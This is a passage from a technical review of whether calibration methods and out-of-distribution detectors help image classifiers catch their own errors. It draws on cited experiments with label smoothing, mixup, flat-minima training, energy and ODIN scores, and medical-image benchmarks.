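The harm varies widely by method and dataset. Label smoothing lowered AUROC by 8 to 11 points on CIFAR-10, but by less than 3 on CIFAR-100. Focal loss never lowered it by as much as a full point. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet110, focal loss removed well over half of the calibration error while AUROC changed by only 0.28 points, so it is better described as useless for catching errors than as harmful. The earlier paper also tested ConvMixer, a newer type of network, on CIFAR-10. AUROC fell from 92.0 to 86.0 with label smoothing and to 91.3 with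 focal loss.

AURC, the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all levels of coverage, also got worse on CIFAR-10. For ResNet110, it rose from about 1.0% to 1.6% with mixup and to 2.6% with label smoothing. Zhu and colleagues list these values multiplied by 1,000, as 9.52, 16.27 and 25.89, so the increases they describe as 6.75 and 16.37 "percentages" are about 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points.

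On CIFAR-100, mixup slightly improved the AURC of ResNet110, from 89.05 to 87.39, even though its AUROC fell, because the mixup network made fewer mistakes. Subtracting the best AURC possible at each network's accuracy leaves 49.71 for ordinary training and 53.38 for mixup, so the ranking got worse. A developer would have to weigh the extra accuracy against the worse ranking.

Whether mixup helps also depends on the threshold. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers, the ordinary ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 accepted 43.3% of the wrong ones, while the mixup network accepted 40.7%. Mixup did better on this measure in five of the six cases. But it lowered the AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 by too much for more lenient thresholds alone to explain, so it must do worse at some stricter thresholds, where a system accepts only its most confident answers.

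Zhu and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet and found a similar decline. All of these models are small by current standards, and none had the extensive pretraining that is now usual. The results show that better calibration can come with worse error detection, but not how often this happens in current systems.

### Why label smoothing disturbs the ranking

If the true probability of the predicted class is *q*, a network that fits the smoothed labels perfectly gives it a confidence of (1 − α)*q* + α/*K*. This rises with *q*, so the answers stay in the same order, and the lower scores don't by themselves explain the damage. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trace the problem to inputs that the network fits badly.

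Their explanation compares the pushes that the two losses exert on a logit during training. For one input, let *q*ₖ be the true probability of class *k* and *s*ₖ the network's softmax probability for it. The gradients, which training follows downhill, are

ordinary loss: *s*ₖ − *q*ₖ

label smoothing: *s*ₖ − (1 − α)*q*ₖ − α/*K*.

Subtracting the first from the second leaves α(*q*ₖ − 1/*K*), which is the extra downward push that label smoothing applies to the logit. For the class that the network predicts, *q*ₖ is the chance that the answer is right, so the push on the winning logit is

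α × (1 − chance of error − 1/*K*).

With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing adds a downward push of 0.085 to the winning logit of an answer with a 5% chance of error, but only 0.03 if the chance of error is 60%. If two answers start with the same confidence, label smoothing therefore lowers the winning logit more for the answer that is less likely to be wrong. Wrong answers end up with relatively higher confidence, and a larger α makes the effect stronger.

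This argument is about gradients during training, but Xia and colleagues found the expected pattern on new images. Among answers with similar softmax confidence, a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing had higher winning logits on its errors than on its correct answers. In a network with ordinary training, the winning logits were roughly the same for both groups.

Cattelan and Silva's adjustment can repair much of this damage by using the information that remains in the winning logit. It divides an input's logits by their overall size, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The logits 3, 1 and 1 produce the same softmax probabilities as 5, 3 and 3, because the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. After the division, the winning logit is 0.90 in the first set and 0.76 in the second, so the answer with the higher original logit moves down the ranking. In label-smoothed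 networks, that answer tends to be the error. Xia and colleagues found that the adjustment brought these networks close to ordinary ones but made little difference to the ordinary ones. A developer can therefore keep any accuracy gained from label smoothing and recover most of the lost ranking performance afterwards.

### Larger models and later tests

Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-S-16, on ImageNet, varying only the amount of label smoothing. They left out mixup and similar methods because these also change the labels. Label smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the networks classified every image, but the advantage disappeared as the networks rejected more images. To reach a 1% error rate on accepted images, every label-smoothed network had to reject nearly every image.

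They also tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs mixed with sketches of the same objects, and accepted the most confident 10% of all answers. The ResNet-50 results were:

| Training | Error rate on accepted photographs | Error rate on accepted sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% |

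The network had never trained on sketches and presumably fitted them less well, so the larger increase on sketches is consistent with the explanation. But even on familiar photographs, the mildest smoothing almost doubled the error rate among accepted answers.

The effect also appeared when networks labelled every pixel of a street scene. In one Cityscapes scene, both an ordinary network and a label-smoothed one wrongly labelled part of the pavement as road. The ordinary network's confidence was much lower there, so a threshold could have caught its error. Label smoothing also worsened AURC in smaller tests on film reviews and tables of customer data, though the effect on the tables was weaker.

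These experiments help explain why some very accurate models ranked their answers badly in the broad surveys of ready-made ImageNet models by Galil and colleagues and by Cattelan and Silva. Xia and colleagues checked the training recipes and found that many of those models used label smoothing. The technique is so common on ImageNet that papers often don't mention it. However, their study didn't focus on calibration, so it doesn't show whether each network that lost ranking ability also became better calibrated.

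The evidence on mixing methods is less consistent. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 77.8%, but AURC on familiar images got worse. They also tested RegMixup, which uses mixup alongside ordinary training rather than in place of it. On a test set that combined CIFAR-100 with similar-looking images of other classes, AURC (times 1,000; lower is better) was 202 with ordinary training, 199 with mixup, 184 with RegMixup and 258 with CutMix. When very different images replaced the similar ones, RegMixup did worse than ordinary training, at 399 against 368.

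These combined figures depend on accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar images, as well as on the ranking of familiar ones. The same is true of the study's results for DINOv3, a large pretrained vision transformer that the team fine-tuned on ImageNet. Both sets of results measure how well a whole system performs, but they can't isolate mixup's effect on catching errors on familiar images.

Researchers have recently proposed label smoothing to protect the calibration of language models. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions worsened their calibration in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the instruction data. It suggests label smoothing as a remedy for the resulting overconfidence. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*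 (2025) reports that the method helps models stay calibrated through this stage of training but seems ineffective for some models with large vocabularies and small internal representations. Both papers recommend label smoothing for its effect on calibration. Given the results on images, a developer who wants to catch a language model's errors would need to check separately whether the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones.

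### Training that improves both

Zhu and colleagues themselves provide the strongest evidence that calibration and error detection can improve together. They tried two methods that search for "flat minima", settings of a network's weights where small changes hardly raise the loss.

**Weight averaging** saves the weights at several points late in training and uses their average in the final network. At each training step, **sharpness-aware minimisation** finds the small change to the weights that would raise the loss most, calculates the gradient at the changed weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Over many steps, this steers training away from weights where a small change would greatly increase the loss.

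Zhu and colleagues expected flatness to help because it should go with wide margins. If a small change to the weights can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, the right answer probably scores well above the others. They had also noticed that AUROC often fell near the end of ordinary training while accuracy was still rising, and hoped flat minima would prevent this. The table shows ECE and AUROC, both in per cent, for two of their six combinations of network and data.

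| Training | ResNet110, CIFAR-10: ECE | AUROC | WideResNet, CIFAR-100: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.83 | 90.13 | 7.10 | 88.50 |
| Weight averaging | 1.10 | 93.77 | 7.10 | 89.69 |
| Sharpness-aware | 2.55 | 94.15 | 5.23 | 88.62 |
| Both | 0.45 | 94.07 | 5.84 | 89.91 |

For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the combination removed nearly nine-tenths of the calibration error and raised AUROC by almost four points. Accuracy only rose from 94.30% to 94.36%, so the gain didn't come from the network making fewer errors. On CIFAR-100, the same network's ECE fell from 14.98% to 2.30% and its AUROC rose from 84.91% to 87.38%.

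The WideResNet results suggest that better calibration did not cause the improvement in ranking. Weight averaging raised AUROC by more than a point without changing ECE, while sharpness-aware training reduced ECE but barely changed AUROC. Flatness is a plausible explanation, but the experiments give stronger evidence that the methods work than that flatness is the reason.

Training for flat minima doesn't cancel the harm from label smoothing. Xia and colleagues trained all their vision transformers with sharpness-aware minimisation, and label smoothing still made confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above errors.

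### The case that proper calibration helps

*Two Sides of Miscalibration* disputes the earlier paper by Zhu and colleagues, arguing that the usual methods correct too much. Many modern networks, especially vision transformers, are underconfident, and a method designed to lower confidence makes the problem worse. If the confidence threshold is fixed, underconfidence also sends more correct answers to a human expert unnecessarily, because more of them fall below the threshold.

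The paper's alternative is a version of temperature scaling that gives each class its own temperature. It adjusts the shared temperature for each class based on the average difference between that class's confidence and accuracy. This can lower confidence for overconfident classes and raise it for underconfident ones, which can also change how answers from different classes rank by confidence. On a ResNet50 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, this reduced ECE from 3.77% to 1.05%.

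The evidence on failure detection is a set of risk-coverage curves, without AUROC or AURC values. The method ranks answers by entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, and removes the least certain first. On Tiny-ImageNet, the class-wise method beat both ordinary training and ordinary temperature scaling, most clearly when it removed between 15% and 40% of the images. On ImageNet, a Swin transformer was the most accurate of the models compared before any images were removed. Before calibration, it lost that lead once 15% of the images were removed, but after calibration it kept the lead up to 30%.

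These results contradict the claim that calibration always harms failure detection. The Swin transformer was underconfident before calibration, so its improvement also fits the earlier finding that temperature scaling tends to help underconfident models. But the results are shown as curves without summary numbers, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the gains are.

The same Tiny-ImageNet experiment also supports Zhu and colleagues on the methods they criticised. Label smoothing, a variant of it and a variant of focal loss all had lower ECE than ordinary training, but only the two temperature methods beat ordinary training at failure detection. The label-smoothed network had the highest accuracy on the full test set but fell behind after 5% of the images were removed. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which methods count as proper calibration.

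### Which answers lose confidence

A training method's effect on failure detection depends on how it changes the confidence of right answers relative to wrong ones. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, label smoothing reduced the average confidence of right answers during training, while flat-minima training reduced confidence mostly on wrong answers and left it high on right ones. Either change can lower ECE, so a lower ECE doesn't show whether a method helps or harms failure detection.

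Results from methods that train the ranking directly support this account. Correctness ranking loss tracks how often the network has classified each training image correctly so far, and penalises the network for giving an image higher confidence than one with a better record. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC from 90.13% to 93.59% and reduced ECE from 3.83% to 1.25%, but lowered accuracy by about two-thirds of a percentage point.

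A method that lowers confidence may not even improve calibration, because the result depends on how well calibrated the network is under ordinary training. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, found that focal loss raised ECE on CIFAR-10 in all four networks tested, in one case from 1.99% to 5.74%. On CIFAR-100 it lowered ECE in three of the four. A pretrained Swin transformer on Tiny-ImageNet had an ECE of 1.62% with ordinary training and 7.69% with focal loss. The temperatures that best corrected the focal-loss networks were all below 1, which suggests underconfidence, although Zhou and colleagues describe focal loss as tending towards overconfidence.

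Zhou and colleagues also restate a result that explains why training for ranking can help calibration more dependably than the reverse. Suppose a network's right answers all score above some threshold and its wrong answers all score below it. A developer could then set the confidence to 1 for every answer above the threshold and replace every other prediction with equal probabilities for all classes. The new confidences would be calibrated, because the answers above the threshold would all be right and a guess among *K* equally likely classes would be right about one time in *K*. The reverse doesn't work in general, because a calibrated network may give every answer the same score, which can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

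## Do methods that detect unfamiliar inputs catch errors on familiar ones?

Methods that detect unfamiliar inputs usually catch errors on familiar ones less well than the plain softmax score. The gap ranges from negligible to very large, depending on the method and the network. Even a method that detects unfamiliar inputs well can be worse than softmax at catching errors, because the inputs that an ideal OOD detector rejects need not be the ones the model is likely to get wrong.

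### Two rules for rejecting an input

Each task has a best possible rule for rejecting inputs, and Zhu and colleagues set the two side by side. For failure detection, suppose that an undetected error costs 1 and that referring a case to a person costs *c*, which is less than 1. If the model answers, the expected cost is the chance that its answer is wrong. For the best possible classifier, that is one minus the highest class probability. A referral costs *c* whatever the answer would have been. The system should therefore refer the input *x* when

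max P(class | *x*) < 1 − *c*.

This is Chow's rule. The earlier hospital example used it with *c* = 0.1, which gave a cut-off of 0.9.

An OOD detector can make two different mistakes, rejecting a familiar input or accepting an OOD one. Suppose these cost the same, and let π be the share of all inputs that are familiar. Near any value *x*, familiar inputs turn up in proportion to π × p(*x* | in), and OOD inputs in proportion to (1 − π) × p(*x* | out), where p is the density of each kind of input. The detector should reject *x* when the second number is larger, which means when

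p(*x* | in) / p(*x* | out) < (1 − π) / π.

If half of all inputs are OOD, the cut-off for this density ratio is 1. The rule doesn't use the classes, so it doesn't depend on whether the model can tell them apart.

An example with one-number inputs shows how much the rules can differ. Two equally common classes have normally distributed inputs, with means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of all inputs are OOD, spread evenly between −10 and 10 with a density of 0.05. The best classifier picks the class whose mean is on the same side of zero as the input *x*. On familiar inputs, it is right with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−4|*x*|)).

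| Input | Highest class probability | Density ratio | Chow's rule (*c* = 0.1) | OOD rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0 | 0.5 | 1.08 | Reject | Accept |
| *x* = 2 | 0.9997 | 3.99 | Accept | Accept |
| *x* = 6 | almost 1 | 0.001 | Accept | Reject |

At *x* = 0, both normal curves have a height of 0.054, so the density ratio is 0.054 / 0.05 = 1.08. The OOD rule accepts the input even though the classifier can do no better than chance there. At *x* = 6, the OOD rule rejects an input that the classifier would almost certainly label correctly if the input were familiar.

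Chow's rule rejects every input between −0.55 and 0.55. This range contains 6.8% of familiar inputs but 76% of the classifier's errors on them. The OOD rule rejects every input below −3.66 or above 3.66, so the two rejected regions don't overlap. The OOD rule removes 63% of the OOD inputs and 4.8% of the familiar ones, but the classifier misclassifies practically none of the familiar inputs removed.

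The contrast is less extreme if the two quantities serve as scores for ranking inputs, without a fixed cut-off:

| Score | AUROC, right answers against wrong ones | AUROC, familiar inputs against OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| True class probability | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Density ratio | 0.88 | 0.85 |

No score can catch errors better than the true class probability. In this example, though, the class probability is far worse than chance at OOD detection, because most of the OOD inputs lie far from zero, where it is close to 1. The density ratio does fairly well at both tasks. It is worse than the class probability at catching errors because it gives low scores to correct answers in the outer tails, at values such as 4 or −4.

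### How OOD methods change the score

Nobody knows the true probabilities or densities for photographs, so practical methods compute a score from a neural network. Four well-known methods work on a network that is already trained.

The **maximum-logit** score is the largest logit. The **energy** score is ln(e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₂ + …), where the *z*s are the logits, and it is large when any logit is large. The energy itself is the negative of this number, but the sign is flipped here so that a higher score means a more familiar input. **ODIN** divides the logits by a very large temperature and slightly alters the image to raise the network's confidence, which tends to rise more for familiar images. **ReAct** caps unusually large activations in the network's last hidden layer and then typically computes the energy score.

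Two other methods change the training. **LogitNorm** divides the logits by their overall size during training, so the network can't reduce its loss by scaling them all up. **Outlier exposure** adds images from outside the known classes and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes on these images.

Two inputs to a ten-class network show why some of these scores are poor at catching errors:

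| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 5, nine of 0 | 0.94 | 5 | 5.06 |
| One of 8, one of 7, eight of 0 | 0.73 | 8 | 8.32 |

The second input strongly resembles two classes, so the network could easily have picked the wrong one, and the softmax score is lower for that reason. The maximum logit does not reflect the close competitor. The energy score is higher because of it, and would have been 8.00 if the competing logit were 0 instead of 7. A higher score makes sense for OOD detection, because strong evidence for two known classes is still evidence that the input is familiar, but failure detection needs a lower score when the network is more likely to be wrong.

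ODIN has a similar weakness. At a temperature of 1,000, the softmax ranking depends almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the average of all the logits. That difference is 4.5 for the first input and 6.5 for the second, so the doubtful second input ranks higher.

### What happened on familiar images

Zhu and colleagues tested all six methods on the same networks and datasets as the calibration methods in the previous section. The table below shows AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet110. The OOD column is an average over six sets of unfamiliar images, and they did not include ReAct or outlier exposure in that comparison.

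| Method | Right answers against wrong ones | Familiar images against OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 84.91 | 74.21 |
| Outlier exposure | 83.81 | – |
| LogitNorm | 79.56 | 82.50 |
| Maximum logit | 77.73 | 76.61 |
| Energy | 76.80 | 76.43 |
| ReAct | 74.87 | – |
| ODIN | 68.95 | 76.55 |

The four methods with both figures all improved OOD detection but made error detection worse, and the loss often outweighed the gain. ODIN gained about 2 points at detecting OOD images and lost 16 at detecting errors. LogitNorm had a much better tradeoff, gaining 8 points and losing 5. The maximum-logit and energy scores don't change the network's answers, so their losses come entirely from ranking those answers less well. AURC also worsened, from 8.9% with the softmax score to 12.9% with energy and 16.8% with ODIN.

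Across three networks and two datasets, AUROC for detecting errors was below the baseline in all 36 comparisons, though some of the losses are too small to matter. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure lowered AUROC by 0.11 points with ResNet110 and 0.05 with WideResNet, less than the usual variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, it lowered AUROC by 1 to 2 points. ReAct was the least predictable method, lowering AUROC by 1 point with WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and by 18 with DenseNet on CIFAR-100. Maximum logit beat energy for all six pairs of network and dataset, though never by much more than a point. This is consistent with the energy score rising when another class's logit is close to the highest.

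Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to the difference between the two rejection rules. They argue that energy-type scores approximate the density ratio, and that training a network to separate familiar from OOD images brings the confidences of its right and wrong answers closer together. The results for outlier exposure suggest that this effect can be very mild. Outlier exposure also keeps the softmax probability as its score, which may help explain the mild effect, but LogitNorm keeps it too and did considerably more harm.

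The same pattern appeared on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and other researchers now treat it as established. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that techniques optimised for OOD detection generally underperform at failure detection, even though researchers often use them as baselines for it.

Conversely, a method that improves error detection can fail to improve OOD detection. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, correctness ranking loss, described in the previous section, raised AUROC for detecting errors from 84.91 to 86.63 but lowered AUROC for detecting OOD images from 74.21 to 72.72, using the same softmax score for both.

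### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Current OOD methods are imperfect, so one might hope that better ones would catch more errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this hope by simulating a detector that never makes a mistake. Their argument starts from a division of inputs into four kinds:

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
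|---|---|---|
| **In-distribution input** | The detector accepts a good answer | The detector accepts an error |
| **OOD input** | The detector rejects a good answer | The detector rejects an error |

The dangerous cases are in the top-right cell, where the input is familiar but the classifier is wrong. One of the paper's examples is an unaltered frog photograph from the CIFAR-10 test set that a ResNet-34 misclassified. An OOD detector that accepts this photograph is scored as correct, because its benchmark tests only whether an input is in-distribution.

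Rejecting the inputs in the bottom-left cell makes the system less useful, because the model classifies them correctly. The cell is empty when the OOD inputs belong to new classes, but it can be large when the inputs have only changed in appearance. The ResNet-34 classified 94% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 80% at a brightness factor of 2. If a researcher counts the brightened images as OOD, a perfect detector rejects four correct answers for every error it catches.

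Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels to reject every OOD image and no others. They tested it in 54 scenarios, which combined three familiar datasets, two types of network and nine OOD sets for each dataset. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the median share of errors it caught was below 93%. It missed a larger share in the scenarios with altered images or deliberate attacks on the network.

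A low miss rate, such as 7%, depends on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate on 10,000 familiar images, and the test also includes 10,000 images from new classes, all of which count as errors. A perfect OOD detector catches all 10,000 errors on new classes but none of the 500 on familiar images, so it misses only about 5% of the total. If the test had only 100 OOD images, the same 500 misses would be 83% of all errors.

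Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors on how well they identified OOD inputs and how well they identified errors, and the two rankings differed. A method called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the internal representations of the training images and rejects anything outside them, clearly caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out in the OOD comparison. ReAct's advantage was also easier to see in the error comparison. This is consistent with ReAct's poor results on familiar images, because the errors here included every answer on an image from a new class.

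OOD detection and error detection even call for different training data. An OOD detector should treat every training image as familiar, including the 127 of 50,000 that the ResNet-34 misclassified, but there is no reason to train an error detector to treat those 127 as safe. When Guérin and colleagues excluded misclassified training images while fitting Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms. The gain is small but statistically clear.

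### How OOD benchmarks punish a good error detector

The usual OOD benchmark gives a detector credit for accepting familiar images even when the model misclassifies them, so a detector that gives low confidence to those errors scores lower.

Suppose a network classifies 760 of 1,000 familiar images correctly. Its score is 0.9 for every image it gets right, 0.3 for every image it gets wrong and 0.4 for every OOD image. A threshold of 0.5 would keep every right answer and reject every error and every OOD image, so for a user this score is perfect. OOD researchers often report FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Accepting 950 of the 1,000 familiar images means accepting images with a score of 0.3, so every OOD image is accepted too and the FPR95 is 100%, the worst possible value. It would be 0% if only the 760 images the network gets right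 counted as familiar.

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the softmax score with GradNorm, an OOD method that uses the size of the network's gradients, on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The softmax score's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all the familiar validation images counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones counted. The network, the scores and the OOD images were the same in both comparisons.

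Zhu, Chen and colleagues propose that a detector should instead accept whatever the model gets right and reject whatever it gets wrong. They set each threshold to accept 99% of the training images that the model classified correctly. On new images, they counted wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected as mistakes. On familiar ImageNet validation images, the softmax score made the fewest mistakes of nine methods in all eight networks for which they give detailed results. For the ResNet-50, its mistake rate was 18.8%, against 22.8% for energy and 25.6% for GradNorm. Accepting every image would have given a rate of about 24%, because a ResNet-50 of this kind gets about that share of ImageNet images wrong. At this threshold, energy was barely better than no detector, and GradNorm was slightly worse. On average over familiar and shifted images, no method consistently beat the softmax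 score by a significant margin.

The penalty also affects newer methods. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024) split the familiar CIFAR-10 images by whether the network had classified them correctly, and tested four OOD methods on each group. All four had more difficulty separating OOD images from the misclassified images than from the correctly classified ones. For GODIN, a version of ODIN in which the network learns a separate temperature for each input, FPR95 was 15.58% with the correctly classified images and 42.68% with the misclassified ones. For another method, it rose from 16.00% to 77.13%.

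The benchmark counts these results as failures of OOD detection, but they are mostly good for a user who wants to avoid errors, because a method that can't distinguish misclassified in-distribution images from OOD images will tend to reject both.

### Do these methods even answer the OOD question?

Li, Lu and colleagues go further and argue that most OOD methods are unsuited to OOD detection itself. Logit-based scores measure doubt between classes, which can be high even for a familiar image. For example, many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one class, and all the logit-based scores indicate much more doubt than usual on these photographs. When Li, Lu and colleagues used the scores to separate these photographs from images of new classes, AUROC was only about 0.6. The models they tested included one pretrained on an internet-scale collection of images.

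Detection scores also often accept unfamiliar inputs as familiar. Across 14 ImageNet models, the softmax, maximum-logit, energy and entropy scores accepted on average more than 60% of OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. All four scores were close to chance on pictures of striped textures.

The same evidence is partly reassuring for failure detection. If a photograph shows both a desk and a lamp but has only one official label, the model is more likely to give an answer that counts as wrong, so low confidence is appropriate.

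Other OOD methods measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. They have a different problem, which is that training does little to teach a network features that don't help distinguish its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs. Training had only required the network to distinguish cats from vehicles, and its representations of cats and dogs overlapped heavily. A standard distance score had an AUROC of just 0.537.

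One experiment tested how much of the problem a better score could fix by training a simple classifier on the internal representations of both familiar and OOD images, which a real detector couldn't do. Even this classifier couldn't separate the two cleanly on difficult datasets. Selecting only the most useful features improved the distance score by more than 10 points on average, but the features that were useful for one OOD dataset were the wrong ones for another. Detection improved slowly as models got larger.

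Estimating the density of familiar inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because the optimal rule uses the ratio of that density to the density of OOD inputs. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An input of −3 is very unusual among familiar inputs, so a density score would flag it. But the familiar density at −3 is nearly 3,000 times the OOD density. No method can calculate this ratio without some information about what the OOD inputs look like.

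Outlier exposure trains a model to recognize unfamiliar inputs, but only using outliers that the developer chose. In a test on CIFAR-10 by Li, Lu and colleagues, it improved detection for most sets of new classes but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also reduced accuracy on altered images of the known classes by more than 10%. A user could therefore face more errors, as well as a different ranking of them.

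Some of the critique depends on treating every change of dataset as something to detect. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on familiar pairs, but its uncertainty scores left more than 95% of the pairs from a second dataset unflagged. That dataset uses the same three labels, so the model may have been right about many of those pairs. Accepting a right answer on an unfamiliar input is a mistake for an OOD detector, but not for a system meant to stop errors. Li, Lu and colleagues themselves say that many users would rather have a model that copes with mild changes than one that flags them.

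### Where the two tasks overlap

OOD methods can catch more errors on familiar inputs when the OOD inputs look like a mixture of known classes. In the two-class example, if the OOD inputs were spread between −1 and 1 instead of between −10 and 10, the OOD rule would reject exactly that interval. The interval contains 16% of the familiar inputs and 94% of the classifier's errors on them. A threshold on the true class probability that rejected 16% of familiar inputs would reject the same ones. Even in the original example, the OOD rule only narrowly accepted *x* = 0, and would have rejected it if 52% of all inputs had been OOD instead of 50%.

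Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and use it to explain why the softmax score is a strong baseline for both tasks. The score detects OOD inputs that fall between classes but misses those that lie far out on one side.

There is also evidence of the overlap in a real network. LeVine and colleagues took OOD photographs of places and found the familiar CIFAR-10 test image closest to each one in the network's internal representation. The network was right on 76.42% of these neighbours, compared with 91.89% of all CIFAR-10 test images, so its error rate was almost three times as high on the neighbours as overall.

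LeVine and colleagues' own OOD method combines the energy score with a learned temperature for each input. During training, the network can reduce its loss by raising the temperature on images it gets wrong, which lowers its confidence in those answers. OOD images tend to land near such images, so they get low scores too. The method therefore depends on the network making some training errors. On handwritten digits, its AUROC for OOD detection was 95.5% after three rounds of training, when training accuracy was 88%. By the eighth round, training accuracy had reached 98% and AUROC had fallen to 7.9%. On CIFAR-10, the method did give misclassified familiar images clearly lower scores on average than correctly classified ones. But LeVine and colleagues didn't compare it with the softmax score at catching errors, so it may still be the worse choice for that.

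Developers can use different scores to detect errors and OOD inputs. The flat-minima training described earlier improved error detection on CIFAR-100 with ResNet110. With the softmax score, AUROC for OOD images fell from 74.21 to 72.92, but with the energy score on the same network it rose to 80.22. The system could use the softmax score for errors and the energy score for OOD inputs. A method called SIRC already combines scores in a similar way, although Li, Sha and colleagues point out that its evaluation still treated familiar and OOD inputs separately.

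Using two scores together rejects more correct answers than using either alone, because each score rejects some that the other would have kept. In the original two-class example, applying Chow's rule and the OOD rule together catches 76% of the errors on familiar inputs and 69% of the OOD inputs, but it sends about 12% of familiar inputs to a person, compared with 7% under Chow's rule alone.

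## What did broad comparisons of confidence scores find?

Broad comparisons found no confidence score that consistently beat the maximum softmax probability at catching errors on familiar images. Many of the alternatives had done well at calibration or OOD detection, which is indirect evidence that success at those tasks doesn't carry over. Studies that measured calibration, OOD detection and error detection on the same networks give more direct evidence. They found clear cases of networks that did well at one but not another, but also some networks that did well at all three.

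### Nine scores on medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues compared the softmax score with eight alternatives:

| Score | Where the confidence comes from |
|---|---|
| DOCTOR | The sum of the squares of all the softmax probabilities |
| Dropout sampling | The average output of ten runs, each with random parts of the network switched off |
| Laplace approximation | A bell curve of plausible weights around the trained ones |
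| SWAG | A bell curve fitted to the weights that the network passes through during training |
| Ensemble | The average output of three separately trained networks |
| DUQ | The distance from the input to the centres of the classes in the internal representation |
| TrustScore | The distance to the nearest training example of another class, divided by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class |
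| ConfidNet | A second network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class |

ConfidNet is the only one of these that learns from the classifier's right and wrong answers. Its second network is trained to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. This equals the ordinary softmax confidence when the classifier is right and can't be more than 0.5 when it is wrong. A perfect estimate would therefore give low confidence to every error, but the second network has to estimate this probability from the image.

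The six datasets covered colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasound scans, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. Bernhardt and colleagues trained each network five times from different random seeds, and built the ensembles from different combinations of three of the five trained versions. They measured AUROC and the share of errors that a system would miss if it accepted 80% of the right answers.

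Bernhardt and colleagues used the same architecture and regularisation for all the scores. They trained every network with dropout and left it on at test time only for dropout sampling. Some earlier studies compared dropout sampling with a softmax score from a network trained without dropout. Because dropout can change what a network learns as well as provide a confidence score afterwards, any difference in those studies could have come from the training.

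None of the alternatives consistently beat softmax across the datasets on either measure. Ensembles made fewer mistakes, raising accuracy on the kidney cells from 66.3% to 68.2%, but they weren't consistently better at ranking the mistakes that remained. TrustScore did well on some datasets but much worse than softmax on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the network's internal representation. The results were similar with two other architectures, although those tests left out SWAG, DUQ and ConfidNet because of the compute they require.

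Softmax performed best in this comparison but was not especially good. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, far better than chance. On most datasets, though, a system that accepted 80% of the right answers would still have missed a large share of the errors.

Some of the benchmark's results are less reliable than others. The breast ultrasound test set had only about 156 images, of which the baseline network misclassified about 40, so only large differences between scores could have been detected. DUQ's accuracy on that dataset was 56%, against 74% for the baseline, and Bernhardt and colleagues report that they struggled to find settings that worked. The colon images for training and testing came from different clinical centres, so that test wasn't strictly in-distribution.

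### Does the result show that the proxies fail?

Bernhardt and colleagues' conclusion about calibration and OOD detection depends on the premise, taken from earlier work, that these methods improve one or the other. Apart from the simulation described earlier, they measure neither property on their own models in the main text. An ensemble might have been no better calibrated than a single network on chest X-rays. If so, its ordinary performance at catching errors isn't evidence that better calibration can fail to improve error detection.

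The benchmark shows that published improvements in calibration or OOD detection on standard photographs are a poor guide to whether a score will catch more errors on these medical images. A hospital could realistically choose a score based on such improvements, so the finding is useful even without the missing measurements. It doesn't support the stronger claim by Zhu and colleagues that such methods do harm, because a method that doesn't consistently beat softmax may still match it.

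### Scores from four research fields

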